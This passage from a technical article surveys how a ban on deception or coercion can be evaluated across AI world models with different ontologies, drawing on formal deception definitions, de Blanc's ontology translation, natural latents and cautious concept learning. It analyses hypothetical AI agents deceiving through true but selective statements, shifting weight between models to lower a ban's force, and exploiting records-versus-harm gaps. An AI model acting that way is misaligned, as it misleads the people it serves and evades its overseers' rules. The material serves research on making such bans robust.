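# Evaluating a prohibition across world models that use different concepts

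## What it means to evaluate a ban inside a world model

A world model is a description of how the world works. Evaluating a prohibition inside one means computing, in the model's own terms, how likely an action is to bring about the forbidden thing. AI safety researchers study this problem because a capable software agent may hold several world models without knowing which is right, while the people who instruct it write their rules in ordinary words. Rules such as "Never deceive anyone" and "never coerce anyone" depend on concepts like belief and threat, which a world model can lack and still predict events well.

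### Models, weights and the forbidden event

A world model, or hypothesis, is a candidate account of how the world works and what an action will cause. Its ontology is the set of objects, properties and variables it uses. Two models can make the same predictions but share almost nothing in their ontologies. For example, a chemist's model of a diamond includes carbon atoms and bonds, while a quantum field model has neither among its basic objects, but both predict that the diamond will scratch glass.

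An agent that is unsure which model is right can give each one a weight. The prior is the weight before the agent looks at the data, and the posterior is the weight afterwards. By Bayes' rule, a model's posterior is proportional to its prior times the probability of the data under that model. If two models each have a prior of 0.5, and the observed data has a probability of 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other, their posteriors are 0.8 and 0.2.

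The ban enters as a prohibition predicate, a yes-or-no variable H that is true when the forbidden thing happens. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use such a variable, which they call harm, and let its probability depend on the model. In their simplest case an agent in state s considers an action a. The model τ gives a probability to each next state s′, and a separate function gives the probability that s′ counts as harmful. Leaving out the reward, which plays no part here:

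$$P(H=1 \mid s,a,\tau)=\sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\; P_{\text{harm}}(H=1 \mid s')$$

The formula assumes that all the models describe states in the same way, so that one harm function works for all of them. The harm function takes a state as its input, and a state is a list of values for the model's variables. If one model's states include what people believe and another's do not, a harm function written for the first cannot be applied to the second.

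Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, illustrates this difficulty with an agent whose task is to make diamonds. Suppose its programmers know only classical atoms, label carbon as type 6, and define diamond as a type-6 atom bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms. This definition works in every model built from classical atoms. But if the models can be arbitrary programs that predict the agent's camera feed, one of them may contain a perfect simulation of the world, and there is no general rule for getting from its code to a count of diamonds. Diamond is an easy case, because people can at least define it precisely in their own terms.

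### Deception as a relation between variables

Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors formally defined deception in 2023. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates their definition as three conditions. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ when S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes φ although φ is false, and S does not believe φ. None of the conditions requires a false statement, and Starace and colleagues point out that true statements and strategic omissions can meet them too.

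The definition is stated in terms of a structural causal game, which is a diagram of variables with arrows showing which variables influence which others. Each variable represents a chance event, an agent's decision, or a utility, which is a quantity an agent tries to maximise. The diagram has no separate variables for belief or intention, but *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) explains how to infer both from behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if it would be content to follow some other policy were that outcome guaranteed.

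The worked example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller either defends or retreats. Its opponent sees this move and then decides whether to attack, but wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for making the move that suits its type: defending if strong, retreating if weak. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its policy alone, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only after a retreat.

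Suppose the signaller is weak. It earns 2 by defending, but would earn 1 if it retreated and the opponent attacked. The opponent holds off, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would attack if it had seen that the signaller was weak. By the definition, then, the opponent believes the signaller is strong, which is false. If the opponent were certain to hold off, the weak signaller would rather retreat and earn 3, so it defends with the intention of making the opponent hold off. By the same definition, the signaller does not believe it is strong, because it defends whether it is strong or weak. All the conditions hold, so the signaller has deceived its opponent even though it said nothing.

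So a model used to judge whether someone deceived must have a decision for each party, a utility for the deceiver, a variable for the fact in question, and enough structure to determine what each party would have done in other circumstances. The judgment also depends on whose model it is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses Louis, who sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car from nerves on the way, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. In a diagram of Louis's beliefs, the uncle and the pedestrian are separate variables, and he did not intend the death he caused. In an accurate diagram, they are one variable. His driving influences that variable and he cares about it, so it meets the graphical criteria for intention. The same event can therefore be classed as intended or unintended depending on how a model represents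 people as variables.

Some researchers define deception without requiring intention. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) counts a signal as deceptive when the receiver forms a belief that differs from the signaller's own and acts rationally on it, and the action actually or potentially benefits the signaller. *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) requires that a system systematically cause false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, but not that false belief be its goal. These definitions remove the need for a variable representing the deceiver's intention, but they still depend on the victim's belief, so a model that doesn't represent beliefs has trouble with all of them.

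### Coercion and its baseline

A model needs different information to identify coercion. *Coercion*, Kiener's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply. To determine whether the victim would be worse off, the model needs a baseline of what they would otherwise have faced.

In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines, the course of events one would normally expect and the course of events that morality requires. They usually agree, but they differ in his case of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning for no reason, and who one day proposes to skip the next day's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer relative to the normal course of events, since the slave stands to gain, but a threat relative to the moral baseline. Nozick used whichever baseline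 the recipient prefers, which adds the recipient's preference to the list of variables.

A purely predictive model can estimate the normal course of events from frequencies, but it has nothing from which to estimate the moral course. This gap is worse than a missing variable for belief, because predicting behaviour more accurately does not narrow it.

Formal and practical treatments define coercion differently. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes it as often involving a threat to make a person worse off relative to a stated baseline. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reports a definition on which the coercer narrows the target's acceptable choices to one, so a world model using it needs a set of options and a cutoff for what is acceptable. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) lists cases for people who have to score real transcripts. It counts a statement that the other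 agent's standing will suffer unless it approves as a threat, but not a deadline or a real outside consequence. By that list, a car seller who says "another buyer is coming at four" would not be making a threat. If he had promised to hold the car until Friday, whether his statement should count as a threat depends on whether the baseline includes the promise.

### A car sale in three models

A sales agent is selling a car that was in a collision two years ago and has since been repaired. When the buyer asks about the car's history, the agent replies that it has had one owner, that the dealer serviced it every year, and that it passed inspection last month with no defects. Every statement is true, but the agent has chosen and ordered them so that the buyer will conclude the car was never in an accident. The agent is under a ban on deception and has three models of the buyer. The numbers below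 are invented for illustration.

| Model | What it contains | Weight | Test for deception | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beliefs | 0.30 | Does the agent intentionally cause a false belief it does not share? | 0.9 |
| B | Only responses to messages | 0.55 | Does the agent make a false statement? | 0.02 |
| C | Stored sentences | 0.15 | Does a false sentence enter the buyer's store? | 0.05 |

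In Model A, the case looks much like the war game. The buyer is willing to pay the price of an undamaged car but would not pay it if he saw the repair bill. The agent knows about the collision, and it would not need to arrange the facts this way if the sale were guaranteed. In Model C, the buyer stores the agent's sentences, which are all true, and there is only a small chance that he adds "never in an accident" himself.

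Model B, which carries the most weight, has no concept that corresponds to belief, so its designers used a test for false statements instead. *Inter-Agent Influence* uses a similar test, which counts as false claims both statements of fact that the source documents contradict and reports of events that the documents would have recorded but did not. The car agent's answers would pass. *ASSERT* (2026), a procedure for auditing generative AI, warns against this narrowing because counting only outright false statements misses omissions that create the same false impression. The 0.02 is therefore correct for false statements, but it does not measure whether the agent creates a false belief, which is what the ban concerns.

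It is also not the only answer Model B could give. Ward's definition reads belief off conduct, and conduct is the one thing Model B has plenty of. If the model can predict how the buyer would respond to a message disclosing the collision, and how he would respond to a clean accident report, then his treating the agent's patter like the clean report would be the behavioural equivalent of a false belief. A test along those lines might well put the probability close to Model A's. On this view the lack of a belief variable in Model B did less damage than a poor choice of substitute. (If Model B covers only messages of the kinds the agent has sent before, and it has never disclosed a collision, this repair is not available.)

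Taken as they stand, these numbers support a wide range of verdicts. An agent that trusted only its heaviest model would put the probability of deception at 0.02. Averaging by weight gives 0.27 + 0.011 + 0.0075 = 0.2885, nearly all from Model A. An agent following the worst-case rule, which rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible model rates the violation above a fixed threshold, would use Model A's estimate of 0.9.

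### What the agent is unsure about

The harm formula separates three things the agent may not know, one of which is the facts. Even if Model A is right, this buyer may distrust car sellers and ask for the repair record, so the figure is 0.9 rather than 1. The formula represents this uncertainty as the spread of probability over next states, which narrows as the agent watches more buyers.

Another question is which model is right, that is, the choice of τ. The agent gives the models weights of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15, and evidence changes these weights only when the models make different predictions. If Models A and B forecast identical purchases in every conversation the agent ever has, the ratio of their weights stays at 0.30 to 0.55.

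The last is what the ban means inside a given model, that is, which harm function to use. An agent could know everything about the buyer and know that Model B is correct, yet still not know whether "deceive" in Model B should mean uttering a falsehood or producing the response that a falsehood would have produced. Arbital describes a similar problem for a diamond-maker that has just learned about neutrons. It can now describe carbon-14 completely, but it cannot work out from that description whether carbon-14 counts as carbon for its goal. The entry concludes that redefining a concept in a new ontology means deciding a question of value, at least in borderline cases.

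Bengio and colleagues handle this last uncertainty by folding it into the posterior, so that each hypothesis combines a way the world works with a reading of the ban. This lets a single calculation cover everything. But observations then bear on the reading only if some of them are about the verdict itself, and even those may not help. Their example is a pair of hypotheses that differ only in the meaning of H, which is true in one when harm has occurred and in the other when someone has recorded harm as having occurred. While the recording works properly, both hypotheses predict the same data, so their relative weight stays where the prior set it.

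Three questions remain. The first is how a ban written for one ontology should carry over to another. Peter de Blanc's method for translating between models is one answer. A commenter on the Arbital entry doubts that a special method is needed, since the system could relearn a word under a new physics by the same process it first used to learn it. If the commenter is right, much depends on how the system learns concepts, and therefore on the second question, which is when a learner should decline to clear a case because acceptable readings of the concept conflict about it. The seller's true but well-ordered answers are such a case.

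Suppose the sales agent averages over its models, has some influence over the weight it gives each one, and earns a commission. Moving 0.25 of weight from Model A to Model B cuts the average probability of deception from 0.2885 to 0.0685, even though the conversation, the buyer and the car stay the same. The agent therefore has a reason to find Model B convincing that is unrelated to the evidence. The remaining question is whether acting on the most cautious plausible model removes this incentive or leaves the agent with a reason to exclude Model A from the plausible set altogether.

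## Theorems and constructions for translating a concept between models

A translation takes a concept defined in one ontology and determines where it applies in another. For a ban, it turns a prohibition predicate H written for one world model into a probability of violation in every state of a different model. Some researchers build the translation from the structure of the two models, and others look for concepts that any rival model must contain. One can also avoid translation by writing the ban in terms that every model already uses.

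### Matching the states of two models

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2018), which first circulated in 2011, describes an agent whose goal is defined on its old model, O₀, but who now believes a new model, O₁. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces a sensor reading. The two models share the same actions and readings, but their states can be completely different.

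De Blanc translates with a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, so each new state gets a probability distribution over old states instead of a single counterpart. He wrote about goals, but a ban works the same way. If H₀(i) is 1 for each old state i that violates the ban and 0 for the rest, the probability that new state j violates it is

$$P(H=1\mid j)=\sum_i H_0(i)\,\phi_{ij}$$

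To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones (despite the notation, it need not be a true inverse). He looks for the pair of maps that best lets each model simulate the other. Translating a new state into old states, using the old model to predict the result of an action, and translating that result back should give an answer close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

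De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q). This is zero when the approximation Q equals P, and it grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that P makes likely. If Tˣ is a model's transition matrix for action x and A is its matrix of sensor readings, the search minimises

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

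(The sensor terms follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra factor in each of them, which makes the matrix dimensions incompatible.)

The method does not use the states' names. If both models have a state labelled "deceived", it will match the two only if they have similar roles in the models' dynamics.

De Blanc's example is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four locations, then learns that it has five. It can step left or right, and its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. He ran a hill-climbing search, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search found several local optima, meaning maps that no small change improves, and after ten runs the best φ was:

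| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

His agent wanted to stand at the right end, and the map sends that goal to the new right end, as one would hope. If the agent must instead never stand at old location 3, the third row of the table is the translated ban. Standing at new location 4 violates it with probability 1, standing at new location 3 violates it with probability 0.496, and standing anywhere else never violates it.

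The 0.496 measures doubt about what the ban means in the new model, so walking up and down the corridor won't reduce it.

The verdict on new location 3 is also fragile. The agent may stand there only because the probability of violating the ban is 0.004 below the threshold of 0.5. Because the corridor is symmetric, we can reverse the order of the locations in both models and swap left with right to get a second map with exactly the same score. Under that map the probability is 0.503, so the ban forbids the agent to stand there. A more thorough search might find a single symmetric map that scores better than both, but it would presumably give new location 3 a probability of exactly 0.5, which is no easier to act on.

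Even the best map is only approximate. In the new model, a step right from location 3 always leads to location 4. Predicting the same step by way of the old model gives location 4 a probability of only 0.36 and location 5 a probability of 0.496, because a model with four locations can't exactly reproduce one with five. Translating the ban into the new model and back also distorts it. Old location 3 gets a value of 0.856 instead of 1, and old location 2, which was always allowed, gets 0.134. An agent that expects to revise its ontology repeatedly should therefore keep the original ban and translate from that each time.

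The two ends of the corridor can be translated because the sensors can distinguish them from everything else. Concealed deception is more like the middle of the corridor. A small version of the car sale, which is not de Blanc's example, shows the problem. In the old model, a misleading message turns the buyer into a "deceived owner" and an honest message turns him into an "informed owner". The two kinds of owner behave identically. The new model has a single state, "owner", because one state is enough to predict what happens. Let p be the probability that φ sends "owner" to "deceived owner". The part of de Blanc's objective that depends on p is −3 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5. Under the translated ban, every sale therefore has a 0.5 probability of deception, whichever message the agent sent. Depending on the threshold, the ban blocks both the honest sale and the misleading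 one or allows both.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. More computing power would not help when the new model has merged two states that the ban needs to keep apart, as in the example of the two owners, because no map between states can separate them again.

### Concepts that any good model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* what property of a concept guarantees that it can be translated into another model, whatever that model looks like. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same joint probabilities to a pair of observables, X₁ and X₂. They may explain the pair with entirely different latent variables, which are quantities they use in the explanation but do not observe. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent variable could work out the value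 of hers.

The answer depends on two properties:

- A latent variable has mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is fixed. The bias of a die mediates between rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from another.
- A latent variable has redundancy if each observable determines it alone. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, since any one patch is enough to read it off.

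Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about the details of a distant one.

Their main theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. For the exact case, suppose Alice's variable is redundant, so that it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Suppose also that Bob's variable is a mediator, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is fixed. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given that value. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So for each value of Bob's variable, Alice's variable can take only one value.

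Redundancy is also necessary. Bob can use X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's variable is a function of whatever variable Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, a function of X₂, which is the definition of redundancy.

A prohibition predicate H therefore needs to satisfy only the redundancy condition for a natural latent, not the mediation condition. Every model that fully explains the connection between two observables determines H if and only if H is redundant over those observables.

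The theorem allows some error. Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a variable falls short of redundancy by how many bits of uncertainty remain about it after seeing one observable. If the mediation is exact, the uncertainty about Alice's variable given Bob's is at most twice that amount. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

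The application to deception here is an inference from Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, since they do not discuss deception. Let X₁ be everything the seller says and files, and let X₂ be everything the buyer does afterwards. Suppose that one sale in ten is deceptive. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the uncertainty about whether a given sale was deceptive is 0.47 bits. If deceived buyers act just like informed ones, observing X₂ does not reduce this uncertainty. The bound is then 0.94 bits, which is more than the initial uncertainty, so it guarantees nothing.

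Now suppose the deception is clumsy. The seller's files contain the repair bill, the buyer complains a month later, and either trace alone is enough to tell correctly whether the sale was deceptive 99 times in 100. The uncertainty left after seeing one trace falls to 0.056 bits, and the bound falls to 0.11 bits. Any model that explains why repair bills and complaints go together must then contain most of the information about which sales were deceptive. The theorem therefore helps preserve a ban on deception across models when the deception leaves at least two clear traces, which skilled deceivers try to avoid.

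Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the models agree about the observables X₁ and X₂, though the models can differ about everything else. But an agent's plausible set may well contain models that disagree about the relevant evidence or do not cover it. The sales agent's Model B, for example, predicts how buyers respond to messages but does not cover the contents of a filing cabinet.

Even identical predictions of what people will observe may not be enough to translate a concept between two models. Under Ward et al.'s definition, whether the buyer holds a false belief depends partly on what he would have done had he seen the repair bill. Two models can make the same predictions about every sale that takes place and still differ on what he would have done. Coercion defined by a moral baseline is even harder to translate, since nothing observable fixes that baseline and the predicate can't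 be redundant over any pair of observables.

### Building a human concept out of an AI's features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use a simpler kind of translation. They represent an ontology as a function λ that takes a trajectory ξ, the full record of what happened in an environment, and returns a list of feature strengths. For a story, the features might include scariness and rule-breaking. A linear ontology translation from an AI's features λ̂ to a human's features λ is a matrix Ψ such that

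$$\Psi\,\hat\lambda(\xi)=\lambda(\xi)\quad\text{for every trajectory }\xi$$

Each human concept is then a weighted sum of the AI's features. Both ontologies describe the same set of trajectories, which two rival world models may not do.

Linearity is also restrictive for a concept like deception. Suppose the AI has one feature that equals 1 when the buyer holds a false belief and another that equals 1 when the seller intends him to hold it. Deception requires both. A weighted sum that gives 0 for a false belief alone and 0 for an intention alone must give each feature a weight of 0, so it also gives 0 when they occur together. The translation therefore exists only if the AI already has a feature for the combination, or other features whose weighted sum can produce it.

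Lang and Forré want to learn what people value from feedback that may rest on mistakes. Their human evaluator sees an observation, forms a belief about how strongly each feature is present, and rates the observation accordingly. If the matrix Ψ also converts the AI's account of those beliefs into the beliefs themselves, then the AI's model "covers" the human's, meaning that the AI's features can express any values and ratings the human's can. If the ratings also leave no ambiguity within the covering model, designers can recover what the evaluator values without knowing which features the evaluator uses.

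One of their examples closely resembles concealed deception. An evaluator rates four blocks of code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, but misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because she believes none of the blocks has a vulnerability, her ratings would be the same whether she hated vulnerabilities or liked them. A system that learns from these ratings could end up rewarding vulnerable code.

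A fifth block solves the problem if the evaluator notices its vulnerability and otherwise sees no difference between it and the misjudged block. Subtracting one rating from the other then gives exactly the weight she puts on vulnerabilities. Designers could likewise recover the ban on deception even if evaluators miss some deceptions, as long as they catch and rate enough others. But the designers must know what the evaluator believed about each case, including the one she got wrong. If they assume she saw the hidden vulnerability, they will conclude that she didn't mind it.

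A finer ontology brings a further difficulty because it contains distinctions that the evaluator doesn't make. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator watches from below as a hand presses a button on a two-by-two grid, and she can't tell some positions from their mirror images. Her feedback is enough to determine exactly what she wants if the covering model must assign mirror images the same value, but not if it may assign them different values. For a ban, this suggests telling the system in advance which new distinctions don't matter. That is feasible for reflections of a square but much harder for deception, because people disagree about which differences matter.

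Lang and Forré propose that, in practice, the covering model could be taken from the internal representations of a large AI model. They draw on research with sparse autoencoders, which map a language model's internal activity linearly to features that people can interpret. The proposal is preliminary, and they do not test it.

### Writing the ban in a shared vocabulary

An agent's inputs are the same whichever model it believes, so a ban written in terms of inputs needs no translation. The goal of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, is defined this way, since AIXI maximises the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, one the agent may try to manipulate. A ban on deception written in terms of inputs has the same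 weakness. If it prohibits any action likely to bring in a complaint from the buyer, it allows a perfectly concealed deception. A ban defined on whole interaction histories, which include the agent's own actions, can rule out particular messages but still doesn't refer to what the buyer believes.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes computations as the shared vocabulary. Hypotheses can have different physical states, but they all use the same list of programs and possible outputs. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and about what the programs output. An operation called the bridge transform uses this belief to determine which programs the universe is running.

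Roughly, the universe runs a program if the state of the physical world depends on the program's output. Suppose a lamp shows red with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 0, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 1. The two distributions differ by 0.6, so the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most 0.4. If the lamp behaved the same way whatever the output, this upper bound would be 1.

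Kosoy and Appel attach value to computations instead of physical states. To define a goal about diamonds, the designer picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning. A history containing diamonds then counts as real if the universe runs the computations that simulate it. They suggest that human preferences could be defined similarly, through a "theory of people" implicit in our brains. A ban on deception would also need such a theory, so somebody would still have to define deception within it. They leave open how to handle a theory that involves chance, as a realistic theory of people surely would.

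They considered giving each hypothesis its own map into a human ontology, but rejected the idea. Once a hypothesis contains a map to paperclips, adding that some physical constant will double if all the paperclips are red makes it only slightly more complex. An adversary could also exploit this by building a world in which such a map is unusually simple. De Blanc's maps seem less vulnerable to this objection, because a fixed procedure computes them instead of each hypothesis supplying its own.

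This framework's treatment of uncertainty creates a more serious obstacle for a ban. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory for learners that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. Such an agent holds a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program, but it can never rule out that the universe runs others too, since a closer look might reveal small details that depend on further computations. From this, Kosoy and Appel derive the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse.

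The monotonicity principle rules out the simplest form of the ban. Let C be the computations in an honest sale and D the computations in which someone deceives a buyer. The ban should give a loss of 0 if the universe runs C alone and a loss of 1 whenever it runs D, but the principle requires C and D together to be no worse than C alone. Programmers could still specify this loss function, but Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent would evaluate its options as though it had a different one. That function gives each situation the greatest loss found in any situation where at least as much is running. Adding D to any situation gives a loss of 1, so the loss is 1 everywhere and the ban gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

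A weaker ban is still possible in Kosoy and Appel's construction for an agent that cares about its own experiences. If the universe runs exactly one complete history of the agent, the loss is whatever the programmers assigned to that history, so an honest history can score better than a deceptive one. If the universe runs several copies of the agent, the loss is that of the best-off copy, so a thousand deceptive conversations would not increase the loss as long as one copy stayed honest. The agent's death must also be the worst outcome, or tied for worst. An agent that could avoid deceiving someone only by shutting itself down would therefore never prefer to shut down, whereas people usually expect that doing nothing will satisfy a ban.

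Kosoy, in a later comment on the post, called the apparent clash between monotonicity and human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) responds with a "conservative" bridge transform, which, roughly speaking, starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs no more computations than the physics requires. The agent no longer has to suppose that D might be running everywhere, so a penalty for running D can take effect.

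Kosoy and Appel had mentioned a similar workaround, but warned that it breaks the guarantee that moving to a more detailed ontology only sharpens earlier conclusions about which computations the universe runs. They also expected it to damage learning. An agent might permit an action because its coarse model showed no sign of D, then find D in a finer model of the same events. The shared vocabulary was meant to keep the ban in force through this kind of change.

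### Quine's objection

Translation between models also faces an older, philosophical objection. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Each meaning fits everything the speaker says and does if the rest of the translation is suitably adjusted, and Quine concluded that there is no fact about which one is right. Wentworth and Lorell begin from the related problem that two models can make the same predictions but have radically different internal structures, which they credit Quine with popularising.

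Wentworth and Lorell's first reply is empirical. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all the possible meanings before they heard the word. Neural networks also appear to contain many concepts that people recognise, and researchers have measured similar internal representations across different networks. Wentworth and Lorell infer that different learners largely converge on the same concepts by default. This is good evidence about concepts like "rabbit", but weaker evidence about deception, which is harder to point at. A ban also has to hold in unusual models as well as typical ones.

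Another reply comes from the theorem on natural latents, which treats two variables as equivalent when each determines the other. It therefore wouldn't distinguish the presence of a rabbit from the presence of an undetached rabbit part. This hardly matters for a ban, because two readings that hold in exactly the same cases prohibit the same actions, even if their meanings differ. Readings are dangerous when they agree in every case so far but differ in later ones, as harm and recorded harm do in Bengio and colleagues' example. If someone learns to tamper with the records, one reading prohibits actions that the other permits. The records then no longer determine harm, so harm is not redundant over any pair of observables that includes them, and the theorem doesn't help with such a pair.

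David Lewis proposed another way to break such ties. Answering a related argument from Hilary Putnam in the 1980s, he held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that a word refers to the more natural candidate when usage leaves the choice open. Harm is plausibly more natural than recorded harm. It is much less clear whether deception in Ward's sense is more natural than making false statements, and a simple predictive model may well use the concept of making false statements instead.

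An agent could also leave the tie unbroken, keeping several translations as separate hypotheses and consulting all of them before acting. In the corridor, both mirror-image maps would be in the plausible set, and the worst-case rule with a threshold of 0.5 would reject new location 3 because one map gives it 0.503. This protects the agent against picking the wrong map, but it still needs a way to limit which translations it considers, because for nearly any action, some contrived reading of "deceive" fits all past cases and prohibits that action.

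## Theory of learning a concept that declines borderline cases

Even within a single ontology, a set of labelled examples can fit many versions of a concept. If a learner sees ten deceptive messages and ten honest ones, rules that classify all twenty correctly can still disagree about the next message. A cautious learner can decline to clear a message when those rules disagree. Learning theorists have worked out when this policy prevents errors altogether, and how many harmless cases the learner must refuse to achieve this.

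### The conservative concept boundary

The goal in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* is to draw a simple boundary around a concept's positive examples that includes as few other things as possible. The page illustrates this with a guessing game in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of a secret concept and 4, 14 and 28 are not. "Odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is also simple and covers far less, and "primes from 3 to 19" is slightly more complicated and covers less still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" covers the least, but it isn't simple because it just lists the examples.

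The burrito problem illustrates why a narrow rule can be useful. A system sees five burritos and five other things, then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the other things contained botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that separates the two groups need not mention poison, so it would accept a poisoned burrito. Showing the system a burrito containing botulinum as a negative example might teach it to avoid botulinum but not ricin. However, the five good burritos contained no poison of any kind, so a rule that accepts only things similar to them may exclude poisons nobody thought to list. The rule must still accept some burritos that are not molecularly identical to any of the first five.

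The boundary has to go around burritos, not pictures of burritos, because a poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical to a camera. Arbital therefore draws the boundary around the causes of the sense data, as the system's world model represents them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has recounted a robotics example he heard from Chelsea Finn. A robot had learned to recognise when a block was in a slot, and then had to put it there. It held the block where the cameras showed it in the slot, although the block was nowhere near. Similarly, a boundary drawn around transcripts can't separate a deceptive seller who is hiding a collision from a seller with nothing to hide, because both can give exactly the same answers.

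Commenters on the entry suggested that this amounts to an ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. But a penalty on training errors doesn't distinguish between the rules in the number game, because each rule labels all seven numbers correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the entry, replied similarly that the examples may be ambiguous in ways that the people supplying them don't know about.

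### Turning the boundary around for a ban

A burrito is something the system is supposed to make, so the dangerous error is to accept something that isn't one. With a ban, the dangerous error is to miss an instance. A learner that drew a narrow boundary around deception would recognise only acts much like the ones it had seen, and would permit every new kind. The concept to keep narrow is "clearly not deception". Narrowing it clears fewer actions, so the region that the agent treats as forbidden grows well beyond the labelled deceptions. (Arbital discusses only goals, and this reversal is an inference from its definition.)

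For example, suppose that in the number game only three rules fit all seven labels. The learner then clears a number only if doing so is safe under all three.

| Number | Odd | Odd, 3 to 19 | Prime, 3 to 19 | Concept is a goal | Concept is a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | cleared | refused |
| 8 | no | no | no | refused | cleared |
| 9 | yes | yes | no | refused | refused |
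| 21 | yes | no | no | refused | refused |

If the concept is a ban, the learner permits only 8. A majority vote would also permit 21, which would be wrong if the teacher meant "odd numbers".

To clear more cases, the learner needs examples of non-instances near the concept's edge. As long as "odd numbers" remains a possible rule, the learner can't clear a single odd number. Labelling another hundred even numbers "no" would not change this, but labelling 21 "no" would eliminate the rule and clear every odd number above 19. For deception, the corresponding examples are honest messages that look a little suspicious, such as one from a seller who mentions the collision, but only late in the conversation. The learner learns much less from flagrant lies and plain disclosures.

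The verdicts also depend on which rules the learner considers. "Everything except 4, 14 and 28" fits all seven labels, and if the learner keeps it as a candidate, it can clear no number that the teacher hasn't already labelled. Contrived translations caused the same difficulty, but here it arises within a single ontology. Arbital's remedy is to require simple rules, which takes a measure of simplicity and a cutoff. A cutoff that is too strict can exclude the rule the teacher meant. For example, "odd numbers, and also 8" fits the labels too, and if the teacher meant that, all three rules in the table wrongly clear 8.

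### Asking when the surviving rules disagree

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) formally defined this kind of caution in *Knows What It Knows* (KWIK). An environment picks a true rule from a set H that the learner knows, then presents cases one at a time. For each case, the learner must either give an answer accurate to within ε or reply "I don't know" and then see the label. The run fails if any answer is inaccurate. The learner must keep the probability of failure below δ and the number of "I don't know" replies under a fixed bound.

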